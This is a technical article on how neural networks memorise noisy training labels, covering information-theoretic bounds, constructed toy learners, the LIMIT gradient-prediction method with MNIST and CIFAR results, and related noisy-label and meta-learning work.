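Baygorrea and Gomes tracked memorisation on MNIST with the same kind of noise, using all 60,000 training images and a network with two hidden layers. After 5 epochs, the network predicted the true digit for 83 percent of the wrongly labelled images. It matched 20 percent of all recorded labels, so the theorem does not yet require it to hold any label information. After 200 epochs it matched 96.3 percent, and the remaining error of 3.7 percent requires at least 2.91 bits of label information per image, or about 175,000 bits in total. Over the same runs, accuracy on test images with true labels fell from a peak of 86 percent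 to 20 percent.

Adding a small amount of weight decay made little difference. Averaged over noise levels from 20 to 80 percent, test accuracy ended 39.5 percentage points below its peak with weight decay and 40.3 points below without it.

### When the bound is loose

Fano's inequality allows log(k − 1) of uncertainty for each wrong prediction, which is exact only if the other k − 1 labels are equally likely. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that the bound becomes loose when the noise is not uniform.

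Suppose 40 percent of the images of each digit are labelled with the next digit, so that some 3s are labelled 4 and some 4s are labelled 5. The label noise is h(0.4), or 0.971 bits per image. For weights that hold no label information, the theorem gives a lower bound of 13 percent on training error, but the true minimum is 40 percent, because such a classifier can do no better than predict the true digit.

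Baygorrea and Gomes derived a similar bound for the information in a network's predictions. Their bound handles this case because it replaces the total number of labels with the largest number that an image of any one class can have, which is two here. The same substitution in the bound for the weights gives the correct minimum of 40 percent. In their runs with uniform noise, the information in the predictions exceeded their bound by only 2 to 3 percent of the label noise on average. Some of the excess came from images for which the network predicted neither the true digit nor the recorded label.

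The bound can also be loose because the weights can hold information about the labels jointly. If two labels are coin flips and the weights store only whether they are equal, the weights hold 1 bit, or half a bit per label. The bound then allows an error as low as 11 percent. The actual error is 50 percent, because the stored bit doesn't help to predict either label on its own.

With uniform noise, a learner can reach the bound, but only if it stores its information efficiently. On the MNIST labels, a learner with 1 bit per image could store exact copies of 31 percent of the labels and name the true digit for the other images, which would give a training error of 55 percent. It could lower the error to 40.5 percent by storing a randomly altered copy of every label, such that each copy matches the training label 59.5 percent of the time and the other nine digits are equally likely when it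 doesn't.

### One weight that holds every label

The theorem rules out low training error when the weights hold little information about the labels. Training error can still be high when they hold a lot, as a learner with a single weight shows.

The training inputs are the numbers 1, 2 and 4, and each has a coin-flip label of 0 or 1. The learner sets its weight to

w = Σ yᵢxᵢ = y₁ + 2y₂ + 4y₃

Each of the eight possible sets of labels gives a different value of w from 0 to 7, so the weight encodes all 3 bits. If w is 5, for example, the labels must be 1, 0 and 1, because 5 is 101 in binary.

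The classifier predicts 1 if wx > 0 and 0 otherwise. All three inputs are positive, so it predicts 1 for every input unless w is 0. It makes no errors if all the labels are 0, and otherwise gets every 0 label wrong. The expected number of 0 labels is 1.5, but 3 · 1/8 = 0.375 of that comes from the all-zero case, which causes no errors. The expected number of errors is therefore 1.5 − 0.375 = 1.125 out of 3, or 37.5 percent.

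The binary bound requires only 0.14 bits of label information in total for a training error of 37.5 percent, but the weight holds 3 bits. The classifier's predictions reveal only whether w is zero, which provides 0.54 bits.

The missing information is still in the weight. A different classifier could divide w by x, round down, and predict 1 if the result is odd. With w = 5, the results for inputs 1, 2 and 4 are 5, 2 and 1, which give the correct labels 1, 0 and 1. This classifier never makes a training error. It uses the same weight, so it has the same label information.

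### Encoded and usable information

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited ability to decode. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an opponent's coded messages, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans but are useless to someone who cannot decrypt them. The paper proposes predictive V-information, which counts only what a specified family of predictors can extract. It equals ordinary mutual information when the predictors are unconstrained. When they are constrained, computation such as decryption can create usable information, although processing data can never increase ordinary mutual information.

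The label information I(w; y | x) is encoded information in this sense. How much of it is usable depends on the method used to extract it from the weights. Running the network is a very limited method because it only applies a fixed formula. The KL term in the decomposition of cross-entropy accounts for the label information that the network does not use.

Training error can miss label information even when the network's predictions reveal it. Baygorrea and Gomes give a counterexample that fits the MNIST data. Suppose a network predicts the true digit whenever the recorded label is correct. When the label is wrong, it predicts the next digit after the recorded one, skipping the true digit. For example, if an image of a 3 is labelled 7, the network predicts 8. Its predictions never match the wrong labels, so its expected training error is 80 percent, the same as for a classifier that holds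 no label information. But anyone who recognises the digits can work out every recorded label from the predictions, so the weights hold all 156,000 bits.

### How one gradient step can encode every label

The one-weight learner is not entirely artificial, because gradient descent can produce the same weight. If a linear model predicts wx, starts at w = 0 and minimises half the sum of squared errors, one step with a learning rate of 1 sets w to Σ yᵢxᵢ.

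Something similar happens in a neural network. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the last layer's weights on one example as

(ŷ − y) zᵀ

Here ŷ is the list of predicted probabilities, y is a list with a 1 for the recorded label and 0 for every other label, and z is the list of values that enter the last layer. At the first step, ŷ and z depend only on the image and the starting weights. Someone who has both can subtract ŷzᵀ from the gradient, which leaves one non-zero row whose position identifies the label.

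If the first step uses the whole training set, the gradients add up, and each row contains the sum of z over the images with one label. Two different sets of labels lead to the same weights only if they produce the same sums. This does not happen if the values in z are real numbers with no special relations between them, so in that case a single step of any nonzero size encodes every label.

In noiseless, deterministic training, label information can therefore reach its maximum before the network has learned anything useful. It then cannot rise when the network begins to fit the wrong labels, which is the change we wanted to measure. The theorem still holds, but it is uninformative for such an algorithm because the bound on training error is zero from the first step.

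Random starting weights can prevent this if the observer doesn't know them, since they blur the traces that the labels leave. Starting weights generated from a fixed random seed are known constants, so they don't blur these traces.

### Noise and finite precision

If we add 0 or 1 to the one-weight learner's w at random, with equal probability, the label information falls from 3 bits to 2.125. If we instead keep only whether w is at least 4, 1 bit remains, which is the label of the third input. Any measured value of label information therefore depends on the precision of the weights and the noise in them.

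In *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, Boué (2019) constructs a smooth function that can reproduce any dataset using a single parameter of unlimited precision, whose digits contain the data. For 1,000 data points with 8 bits each, the parameter needs about 8,000 bits, or 2,400 decimal digits, far more than standard number formats provide. The noisy MNIST labels would need about 47,000 digits. Boué expects the function not to generalise, because it copies the data without learning anything from it.

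Standard number formats limit each weight to a few dozen bits, but the network in Harutyunyan and colleagues' comparison has about 1.2 million weights. At 32 bits each, they can hold 38 million bits, over 200 times the information in the label noise. Ordinary rounding therefore need not stop such a network from encoding every label.

Researchers met the same difficulty when measuring how much information a network's hidden layers carry about its input. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that for many deterministic networks this information is infinite if the input is continuous, and a constant that does not depend on the weights if the input is discrete. In both cases the network encodes the input in arbitrarily fine variations of its internal values. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) deals with this by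 adding noise to those values. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) instead uses networks with low-precision values, where the information can be calculated exactly and is not trivial.

Label information depends on how much noise is added. Harutyunyan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the gradients to simplify their formulas, and note that a standard deviation below 10⁻⁹ is enough for this. Noise this small can hardly hide the label of a single image, which changes the gradient by far more. Achille and Soatto instead add noise to the weights, and training makes it as large as it can be without spoiling the predictions. This noise can erase labels that are encoded only in the last digits of the weights, while preserving the information that the network needs for its predictions.

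## Training a classifier on predicted gradients: the LIMIT algorithm

Harutyunyan and colleagues could not add I(w; y | x) directly to the training loss. It is a property of the whole training procedure, so minimising it would mean searching over training algorithms instead of weights. It is also too hard to compute.

They therefore looked for a substitute that works one batch at a time. The result was LIMIT ("limiting label information memorization in training"), the method from the MNIST comparison, which updates a classifier using gradients predicted by a second network. LIMIT aims to limit only what the weights store about the labels, whereas Achille and Soatto's penalty also restricts what they store about the images.

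### From weights to gradients

Anyone who knows the starting weights w₀ and every gradient g₁, …, g_T used in training can recompute the final weights. The final weights therefore reveal no more about the labels than w₀ and the gradients do together. Since w₀ by itself reveals nothing about the labels,

I(w; y | x) ≤ I(g₁, …, g_T; y | x, w₀)

The chain rule splits the right side into one term per training step:

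I(g₁, …, g_T; y | x, w₀) = Σ I(gₜ; y | x, w₀, g₁, …, gₜ₋₁)

Each term is the information that one gradient adds to what the earlier gradients revealed. The sum can be much larger than the information in the final weights, because later steps may erase what earlier steps stored.

The published inequality does not condition on the initial weights w₀, so it can fail. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability, and one coin-flip label y. The loss is ½(w − y)² and the learning rate is 1. The gradient is w₀ − y, so one step sets the weight to y, and the weight then holds 1 bit of information about the label. The gradient alone holds only half a bit, because it is zero half the time, and a zero gradient gives no information about the label. Given w₀, the gradient holds the full bit. The rest of the derivation is unaffected if we treat w₀ as known.

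A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities ŷ. Labels enter backpropagation only through the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits, which is ŷ − y, where y again marks the recorded label with a 1. All the other gradients are computed from this one, so it is enough to control the label information in this gradient.

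### A penalty that was too weak

The information in one gradient depends on how uncertain that gradient is to someone who has the images but not the labels. This is hard to estimate, because each image comes with only one recorded label. Harutyunyan and colleagues use a second network, with parameters φ, that looks at the image and predicts a distribution q_φ for the gradient. Cross-entropy is never smaller than entropy, so

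H(gₜ | x, earlier gradients) ≤ E[−log q_φ(gₜ | x, earlier gradients)]

The tiny Gaussian noise mentioned earlier keeps these entropies finite. The first method adds the right side to the classifier's loss, which penalises gradients that the second network cannot predict from the image.

This penalty has no effect if it is applied to the gradient at the logits. Someone who knows the image and the current weights also knows ŷ, so ŷ − y reveals exactly as much about the label whatever the weights are. For the last layer's weights, whose gradient is (ŷ − y)zᵀ, the penalty becomes

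λ · ‖z‖² · ‖y − s(r_φ(x))‖²

where s(r_φ(x)) is the second network's list of class probabilities and λ sets the strength. The classifier can reduce this only by making z smaller. That does little to hide the label, which remains readable until z is about as small as the added noise. On MNIST with 80 percent of the labels wrong, the penalty raised test accuracy only from 87.2 to 89.3 percent.

### The LIMIT update

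LIMIT doesn't penalise the true gradient. It replaces it with the predicted one. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The classifier computes its probabilities ŷ for a batch of images.
2. The second network computes its own probabilities s(r_φ(x)) for the same images. The predicted gradient at the logits is μ = ŷ − s(r_φ(x)).
3. The algorithm either uses μ as it is or adds random noise to it.
4. Backpropagation carries the result through the classifier and updates w.
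5. The second network is compared with the true gradient, ŷ − y, and φ is updated to reduce the prediction error plus a penalty β‖μ‖².

Suppose an image of a 3 carries the wrong label 7, and the classifier gives every digit a probability of 0.1. The true gradient is −0.9 for 7 and 0.1 for every other digit, so ordinary training would raise the probability of 7. If the second network gives 3 a probability of 0.64 and each other digit 0.04, the predicted gradient is −0.54 for 3 and 0.06 for the others, so training on it raises the probability of 3 instead.

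The prediction error has a simple form, because ŷ cancels:

μ − (ŷ − y) = y − s(r_φ(x))

Apart from the β penalty, the second network is thus an ordinary classifier trained on the noisy labels, and the first network is trained to match its probabilities. This is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns from the outputs of a "teacher". Harutyunyan also sees LIMIT as a partial justification for co-teaching, an earlier method in which two networks choose training examples for each other.

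The two versions of LIMIT differ in how they measure the teacher's error. The Gaussian version uses squared error, which is lowest on average when the teacher predicts the true frequencies of the labels. On the noisy MNIST data, these frequencies are 0.2 for the correct digit and 0.089 for each of the others. The Laplace version uses absolute error, which for a list of probabilities equals 2(1 − p), where p is the probability given to the recorded label. This error is lowest on average when the teacher puts all its probability on the most common label, so an ideal Laplace teacher would pass clean labels to the classifier. Harutyunyan and colleagues expected the Laplace version to learn more slowly but to be more robust to noise.

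### Does the predicted gradient contain label information?

Harutyunyan and colleagues write that updating with predicted gradients makes the label information in each gradient zero if φ is constant or depends only on the images. The algorithm does not meet this condition, because step 5 trains φ on the labels.

It also could not meet the condition and still learn from the labels, because the classifier receives label information only through φ. If φ did not depend on the labels, the classifier's weights would not either, and it could not learn from the training set which digit is called "3".

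During the first pass through the data, the teacher predicts each batch's gradient before training on that batch's labels. The prediction can still contain information about the labels of earlier batches. From the second pass on, the teacher has already trained on the labels of every batch whose gradient it predicts. If it has memorised those labels, its predicted gradients are close to the true ones, and the classifier can memorise the labels too. Harutyunyan and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier can overfit if the teacher does, so they penalise the size of the predicted gradients.

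LIMIT can still reduce memorisation in practice. A teacher that has learned what 3s look like, but not which ones were mislabelled, passes on the general pattern without the individual mistakes. Whether this happens depends on how the teacher is trained.

### What the norm penalty guarantees

Proposition 3.1 of the paper limits label information without any assumption about φ. Suppose each update uses g = μ + ε, where ε is independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each of d components, and the expected squared length of μ is at most L². Then

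I(gₜ; y | x, earlier gradients) ≤ (d/2) · log(1 + L²/(dσ²))

The proof first bounds the entropy of g. The expected squared length of g is at most L² + dσ², and a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions within that limit. Subtracting the entropy of the noise gives the bound, which is small when the gradient is short relative to the noise, whatever the gradient encodes.

With ten classes, d is 10, and the largest σ that Harutyunyan and colleagues tried was 0.3. The squared length of μ, a difference between two lists of probabilities, can be as large as 2, which makes the bound 8.4 bits per image per step. A bound that large is useless because each MNIST label contains only 3.26 bits of noise. The bounds also add up over training, which lasted up to 400 passes through the data. For the total over 400 passes to stay below the label noise, the average squared length would have to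 be below about 0.001.

The penalty β‖μ‖² encourages short gradients but doesn't limit their length. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that LIMIT trained faster and worked well without the noise in step 3, so they made the noiseless version their main method. The bound is infinite when σ = 0, so the proposition gives no guarantee for that version.

A short gradient without noise can still reveal its label. Suppose the teacher can fit every training image separately, and it minimises squared error plus β‖μ‖². Its best prediction is then

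μ = (ŷ − y)/(1 + β)

At β = 10, this is the true gradient scaled by 1/11, and anyone who knows ŷ can recover the label from it. The smaller gradient may not slow memorisation much, because Adam, the optimiser Harutyunyan and colleagues used for most of their baselines, largely cancels a uniform change in gradient size.

In experiments on MNIST with 80 percent label noise, larger values of the penalty weight β reduced overfitting to the training labels and usually improved test accuracy. This is probably because the penalty pulls the teacher towards the classifier's current predictions, so a single wrong label has less influence on the teacher. The results support using the penalty as a practical regulariser, but they do not guarantee anything about I(w; y | x).

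The proposition fails for Laplace noise of the same variance, though the paper claims it holds there too. The proof subtracts the entropy of the noise, so it needs a lower limit on that entropy, but the paper supplies an upper limit. For example, let μ be +1 or −1 according to a coin-flip label, and add Laplace noise with variance 2. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.292 bits, but the noisy value holds 0.357 bits about the label. A correct version adds 0.072 nats per component to the bound, or about 1 bit per step for ten classes.

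### Results on MNIST

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested LIMIT in 2020 on MNIST with the uniform noise described earlier. Both networks were small and convolutional. For each method, they kept the model that did best on validation images with equally noisy labels, then measured its accuracy on test images with correct labels. The cross-entropy baseline therefore also benefited from stopping before it had memorised too much.

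The table shows average test accuracy over five splits of the data, with 80 percent of the training labels wrong. The LIMIT rows are for the noiseless version.

| Method | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | 48,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.0% | 69.9% | 87.2% |
| Cross-entropy, Gaussian noise in gradients | 25.9% | 51.9% | 85.3% |
| Cross-entropy, Laplace noise in gradients | 30.2% | 53.1% | 74.5% |
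| Absolute error | 25.1% | 74.6% | 93.2% |
| DMI | 30.3% | 79.0% | 88.8% |
| Soft penalty | 28.8% | 67.0% | 89.3% |
| LIMIT, Gaussian | 37.1% | 82.0% | 94.7% |
| LIMIT, Laplace | 35.9% | 93.9% | 97.7% |

DMI is a loss function based on the determinant of the table that compares predicted with recorded labels.

The two baselines with added noise test whether LIMIT works only because it makes the gradients noisier. With all 48,000 images, their results varied widely between splits, but both did worse on average than plain cross-entropy, so LIMIT's gain must come from the gradient predictions.

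Part of the Laplace version's advantage comes from absolute error. A classifier trained directly with this loss reached 93.2 percent accuracy, and using absolute error to train a teacher instead added another 4.5 points. Adding noise in step 3 made little difference to the Laplace version, which scored 97.6 percent with it. The Gaussian version with noise, the only one the proposition covers, scored 93.4 percent.

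At 89 percent noise the task is close to impossible, because the correct digit is only slightly more common than each wrong one. Each label carries less than 0.001 bits of information about the true digit. Cross-entropy scored 13.2 percent and the Laplace version 28.6 percent.

### Results on harder datasets

For CIFAR-10, both networks were ResNet-34s trained on 40,000 images. Harutyunyan and colleagues noticed that on harder datasets, a teacher's poor early predictions can damage the classifier's starting weights, so they added a variant whose teacher starts as the best cross-entropy model. The table gives test accuracy, and each LIMIT column shows the better of the Gaussian and Laplace versions.

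| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Cross-entropy | DMI | LIMIT | LIMIT, pretrained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 81.0% | 85.0% | 88.2% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 69.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 38.8% | 38.9% | 38.7% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 44.9% | 46.1% | 58.4% | 60.8% |
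| Clothing1M, about 40% | 68.91% | 71.19% | 70.35% | 71.39% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from one run per setting, so they don't show how much the results vary between runs. LIMIT was clearly ahead at 20 to 60 percent noise, but at 80 percent it did no better than cross-entropy unless the teacher was pretrained.

The pretrained teacher has already learned from all the training labels before LIMIT begins. This variant is the furthest from the condition for zero label information, yet it gave the best results at every noise level on CIFAR-10. What seems to matter is whether the teacher has learned the general pattern, not whether it has avoided the labels. (DMI also starts from the best cross-entropy model, so the comparison with it is fair in this respect.)

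On CIFAR-100, the Laplace version reached only 49.5 percent accuracy without pretraining. The gradient of absolute error is proportional to the probability of the recorded label, which starts at about 0.01 with 100 classes, so the teacher learns very slowly. A classifier trained directly with absolute error reached only 1.8 percent.

On Clothing1M, a set of a million images of clothes in 14 categories with real labelling errors, LIMIT beat DMI by 0.2 points. Each result has an error margin of about 0.4 points, so the two were effectively tied. Real errors depend on the image, so a teacher can learn a systematic mistake as easily as a correct rule.

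### Finding mislabelled images

The distance between the predicted and the true gradient can also help find wrong labels. Because of the cancellation above, this distance measures how far the teacher's prediction is from the recorded label. Harutyunyan and colleagues report the AUC of this score, which is the probability that a random mislabelled image scores higher than a random correctly labelled one. The AUC was 99.87 percent on MNIST with 80 percent noise, and 91.1 percent on CIFAR-10 when 40 percent of the labels in certain classes were replaced by the label of a similar class, such as "dog" for "cat".

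These figures are also evidence that the teacher had not learned to predict most of the wrong labels. If it had memorised them, the distance would be near zero for every image and the score would be useless. The figures do not rule out that the teacher's weights hold label information that does not show in its predictions.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method for finding wrong labels after a network has memorised them. The method divides each training example's gradient by its total size. Fitting a label makes the gradient smaller, and the division removes this effect while keeping the pattern of which weights would change. The method flags an example if its pattern fits another class better once the example is relabelled as that class.

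They tested this on the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10, 40 percent of which are wrong, using networks that had fitted at least 99 percent of the wrong labels. The AUC was 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for scores based on the loss or the size of the gradient. So a memorised label that looks correct in a network's predictions can still be recognised from its gradients.

### Noisy-label training in 2025 and 2026

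LIMIT's accuracy on heavily corrupted data is now far behind the best. *XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a nominal noise rate of 90 percent. About 81 percent of the labels are actually wrong, because the paper's formula can replace a label selected for corruption with the correct one. LIMIT's result at the closest noise level, 80 percent wrong labels, is 44.3 percent. On CIFAR-100, XMix reaches 80.3 percent with about half the labels wrong, while LIMIT reached 60.8 percent with 40 percent wrong.

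XMix first trains briefly on all the labels and keeps the images with low loss, since networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. It then adds images that look similar to these and have the same recorded label. For the remaining images, it replaces the recorded label with one predicted from similar images. The loss no longer includes the replaced labels, so memorising them does not directly reduce it.

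The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIMIT, because XMix measures similarity with DINOv2, an image network pretrained on other data. But ProMix, the method this version of XMix extends, reaches 93.4 percent at the same noise rate without DINOv2. DivideMix, an older method of the same kind, reaches 76.0 percent.

Progress is smaller at low noise. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports 92.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent of the labels wrong, about the same as LIMIT's 92.4 percent, although the newer method also uses a small set of clean labels.

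The accuracies of recent methods on Clothing1M are not directly comparable, because only some of the methods use clean labels. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) trains an ImageNet-pretrained network on the noisy set. *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) also learns from the validation set, whose 14,000 images have clean labels, and *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* uses a subset of those images.

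### A penalty on the weights in meta-learning

*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) limits a related quantity by penalising the weights instead of changing the gradients. In meta-learning, a model trains on many small tasks, each with its own training and test examples, so that it can learn a new task from a few examples. The model can fail by memorising the answers to the tasks it trained on and ignoring the examples it is given for a new task.

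Yin and colleagues give the shared weights a Gaussian distribution with learned means and variances, and penalise its KL divergence from a standard Gaussian. The average divergence is an upper bound on the information the weights hold about the tasks' test labels and training examples, given the test inputs. Unlike LIMIT's claim of zero information, this bound holds even though the weights are trained on the labels. But it is less selective because, like Achille and Soatto's penalty, it also counts information about the images.

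In one experiment, each task was to predict how far an object in an image had been rotated from its reference position. The model was trained on 50 objects and tested on 15 new ones. A model can work out a new object's reference position only from the task's training examples, but it can memorise the reference positions of the 50 objects it was trained on and do well on them without using any examples.

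MAML, a standard meta-learning method, had a mean squared error of 5.39 on the new objects, averaged over five runs, with rotations measured on a scale from 0 to 10. Adding the KL penalty reduced the error to 2.26. The penalty applied only to weights that stay fixed when the model adapts to a new task, so the model could still learn from the examples.

Restricting all the weights worked much less well. For another meta-learning method, the conditional neural process, the error was 8.48 without a penalty and 7.73 with a similar KL penalty on every weight. It fell to 2.89 when the penalty covered only the part of the network that encodes the images.

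Yin and colleagues describe this failure as memorising functions rather than labels. Once a model has stored an object's reference position, it can also predict the rotation in new images of that object, whereas storing a randomly assigned class label helps with only one training image.

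## Three constructed learners that separate label information from full information

Harutyunyan and colleagues justify LIMIT's focus on label information with a generalisation theorem that is about full information, I(w; S), instead. Three learners simple enough to analyse by hand show how much the two quantities can differ, and which part of the generalisation gap each limits.

### The Xu–Raginsky bound

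Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, bounded the generalisation gap using the information that the weights hold about the training set:

|E[gap]| ≤ √(2σ² · I(w; S)/n)

The information is in nats, and the expectation averages over training sets and training runs. The constant σ limits how much the loss varies between examples. A random variable U is σ-sub-Gaussian if, for every real number λ,

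log E[exp(λ(U − E[U]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2

The theorem requires the loss on a random example to be σ-sub-Gaussian for every setting of the weights. A Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ satisfies the σ-sub-Gaussian condition with equality, so a σ-sub-Gaussian variable strays from its mean no more easily than that Gaussian does.

Any loss between a and b meets the condition with σ = (b − a)/2. For the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, σ is 1/2 and the bound becomes √(I(w; S)/(2n)). Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the theorem covers it only if the predicted probabilities stay away from zero. If they never fall below 0.001, the loss lies between 0 and 6.9 nats, and the bound is 6.9 times as large as for the 0-1 loss.

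The proof compares two ways of pairing weights with a training set. In the real pairing, the weights come from training on that set. In the independent pairing, they come from training on some other set, so the training set in the pair works like test data and the average gap is zero. I(w; S) is defined as the KL divergence of the real pairing from the independent one.

A result called the Donsker–Varadhan formula limits how much an average can change between the two pairings. For any function F of the weights and the training set,

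E_real[F] ≤ KL(real ‖ independent) + log E_independent[exp(F)]

Let F be λ times the gap. In the independent pairing, the gap of any fixed classifier is an average of n independent σ-sub-Gaussian terms with mean zero, so the last term is at most λ²σ²/(2n). This gives

λ · E[gap] ≤ I(w; S) + λ²σ²/(2n)

Dividing by λ and setting λ = √(2n · I(w; S))/σ gives the upper limit on the gap. Negative values of λ give the lower limit.

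Xu and Raginsky's proof has a flaw here. They apply the formula to the training loss instead of the gap, and assume that a loss that is sub-Gaussian for each fixed classifier is equally sub-Gaussian when the classifier is random. This assumption can fail because differences in expected loss between classifiers add variation. The theorem still holds, because Hellström and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting each classifier's expected loss first, as in the outline above.

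For the 0-1 loss, the bound is below 1 only if the weights hold less than 2 nats, or 2.89 bits, per training example. It shrinks with more data only if I(w; S) grows more slowly than n. The bound limits the average gap, in which positive and negative gaps can cancel. To bound the average absolute gap, Xu and Raginsky add log 2 to the information.

### A lookup table on noise-free labels

Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 if the input is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The first learner stores every training example in a table, in order. It returns the stored label for an input in the table and 0 for any other input.

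The learner's training error is zero. A new input has no chance of exactly matching a stored one, so the learner answers 0 to every new input and is wrong half the time. The gap between its training and test error is therefore 1/2, however many examples it stores.

The inputs determine the labels, so label information is zero. Input information is infinite because the table stores real numbers to unlimited precision, so the Xu–Raginsky bound is infinite too. If each input has only 32 random bits, the table holds 22.2 nats per example and the bound falls to 3.3, still far above the largest possible generalisation gap of 1.

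### A constant classifier that copies an input

The second learner receives the same data but always predicts 0. It also copies its first training input into a weight that the classifier never uses.

This single copy makes both I(w; S) and the bound infinite. But the predictions do not depend on the training set, so the average training error equals the test error, 1/2, and the generalisation gap is zero. Harutyunyan calls it counter-productive that information in unused weights affects such bounds when it has no effect on generalisation.

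An earlier bound by Russo and Zou, which Xu and Raginsky extend to infinitely many possible classifiers, largely solves this problem. It replaces the training set in I(w; S) with a list of the training losses of every classifier the learner could produce. The second learner can produce only one classifier, so the list has one entry, the share of training labels equal to 1. One input carries about 1/(2n) nats of information on that share, so the bound falls to about 1/(2n). The bound stays infinite for the lookup table because the losses of all possible tables identify the training inputs. Xu and Raginsky prefer I(w; S) because it can be much easier to evaluate.

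Newer bounds that compare the same two pairings do not apply to the copying learner either. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) bounds the probability that a single training run has a large gap, using many measures of divergence besides KL. Its bounds require that any event with probability zero in the independent pairing also has probability zero in the real one. The copying learner violates this requirement because its spare weight always equals the first training input in the real pairing and never does in the independent one.

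### An interpolator of noisy labels

The third learner fits all the recorded labels of MNIST when 80 percent of them are wrong. As for every interpolator, its label information equals the label noise, here 2.26 nats per image. Even if it held no information about the images, the bound for the 0-1 loss would be

√(2.26/2) = 1.06

This exceeds the largest possible gap, so it guarantees nothing. More data doesn't help, because the information grows in proportion to the number of images. Nikolaou derives the general floor for any interpolator, √(2σ²H), where H is the label noise per example in nats.

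The gap is also large, because training error is zero but no classifier can predict new labels from the same noisy source with an error below 80 percent. For labels with uniform noise, the table compares the smallest gap an interpolator can have with the smallest value of the bound.

| Labels | Smallest possible gap | Smallest possible bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ten classes, 1% wrong | 0.01 | 0.20 |
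| Two classes, 10% wrong | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Two classes, coin flips | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Ten classes, 80% wrong | 0.80 | 1.06 |

The bound is loosest, relative to the gap, when few labels are wrong. With 1 percent of labels wrong, an interpolator's bound is at least 20 percentage points, although its gap may be only 1 point.

These floors leave out input information, which can be large in a good interpolator. Suppose an interpolator of the noisy MNIST labels names the true digit for 99 percent of new images. On its training images it must reproduce the wrong labels, so it misnames 80 percent of the digits there. The event "the classifier misnames this digit" therefore has probability 0.8 in the real pairing and 0.01 in the independent one. The main tool of Liu and colleagues is that the divergence between two distributions is at least the divergence between the probabilities they give to a single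 event. For each image this is

0.8 · log(0.8/0.01) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.99) = 3.19 nats

The images are independent, so these amounts add up. The interpolator must hold at least 3.19 nats of input information per image on top of its 2.26 nats of label information, because it must recognise its training images. This raises the floor of the bound from 1.06 to 1.65. An interpolator that also misclassifies 80 percent of new digits does not need this extra information, so the better classifier has the higher floor.

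### What zero label information leaves open

Label information cannot exceed the label noise, so with finitely many classes it is never infinite, unlike the input information of the first two learners. If the distribution is fixed and the inputs determine the labels, there is no label noise, so label information is zero for every learner. The lookup table has zero label information and a gap of 1/2. If it answered new inputs with the opposite of the correct label, its label information would still be zero and its gap would be 1. Therefore, no function of label information alone can give a useful bound on the gap.

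The difficulty remains if we treat the labelling rule as unknown. Suppose the cut-off between the two labels is a random number between 0 and 1, and the lookup table stores 1,000 examples. Given the inputs, there are 1,001 possible sets of labels, with an average entropy of 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1001, or about 6.5 nats. The table therefore holds about 6.5 nats of label information, all of it about the cut-off. Substituting this amount for I(w; S) in the Xu–Raginsky formula gives 0.057, but the average gap is still 1/2.

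Full information does not separate good learners from bad ones here either. With the cut-off back at 1/2, a learner can store only the midpoint between its largest input labelled 0 and its smallest input labelled 1, and predict 1 for any input above it. This learner makes no training errors, and its average test error is about 1/(2n), or 0.05 percent with 1,000 examples. Yet it has zero label information and infinite input information, just like the lookup table. Its input information is infinite because the midpoint is a continuous function of the inputs.

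Rounding the midpoint to two decimal places leaves 101 possible values, so the rounded midpoint holds at most log 101 ≈ 4.6 nats of information. With 1,000 examples, the Xu–Raginsky bound falls from infinity to 0.048. Rounding lowers accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

### What label information does bound

The lookup table fails on new inputs, but it would correctly predict all fresh labels drawn for its training inputs, because the inputs determine the labels. This suggests splitting the gap into two steps.

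Let the same-input loss be the average loss on the training inputs when a fresh label is drawn for each input from its true label distribution. The first step, from the training loss to the same-input loss, changes only the labels, and the second, from the same-input loss to the expected loss on new examples, changes the inputs.

Label information bounds the first step. For losses between 0 and 1,

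|E[same-input loss − training loss]| ≤ √(I(w; y | x)/(2n))

The proof repeats the earlier argument with the inputs held fixed:

1. Fix the list of training inputs x. The examples are independent, so the labels remain independent of one another given x.
2. In the real pairing, the weights come from training on x with the recorded labels. In the independent pairing, they come from training on x with another draw of labels. The KL divergence between the two is the information that the weights hold about the labels for this particular x.
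3. Let F be λ times the difference between the same-input loss and the training loss. In the independent pairing, this difference is, for any fixed classifier, an average of n independent terms with mean zero. Each comes from a loss between 0 and 1, so the logarithm of the average of exp(F) is at most λ²/(8n).
4. Choosing the best λ bounds the difference for this x by √(information/(2n)).
5. Averaging over x gives the result, because the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average.

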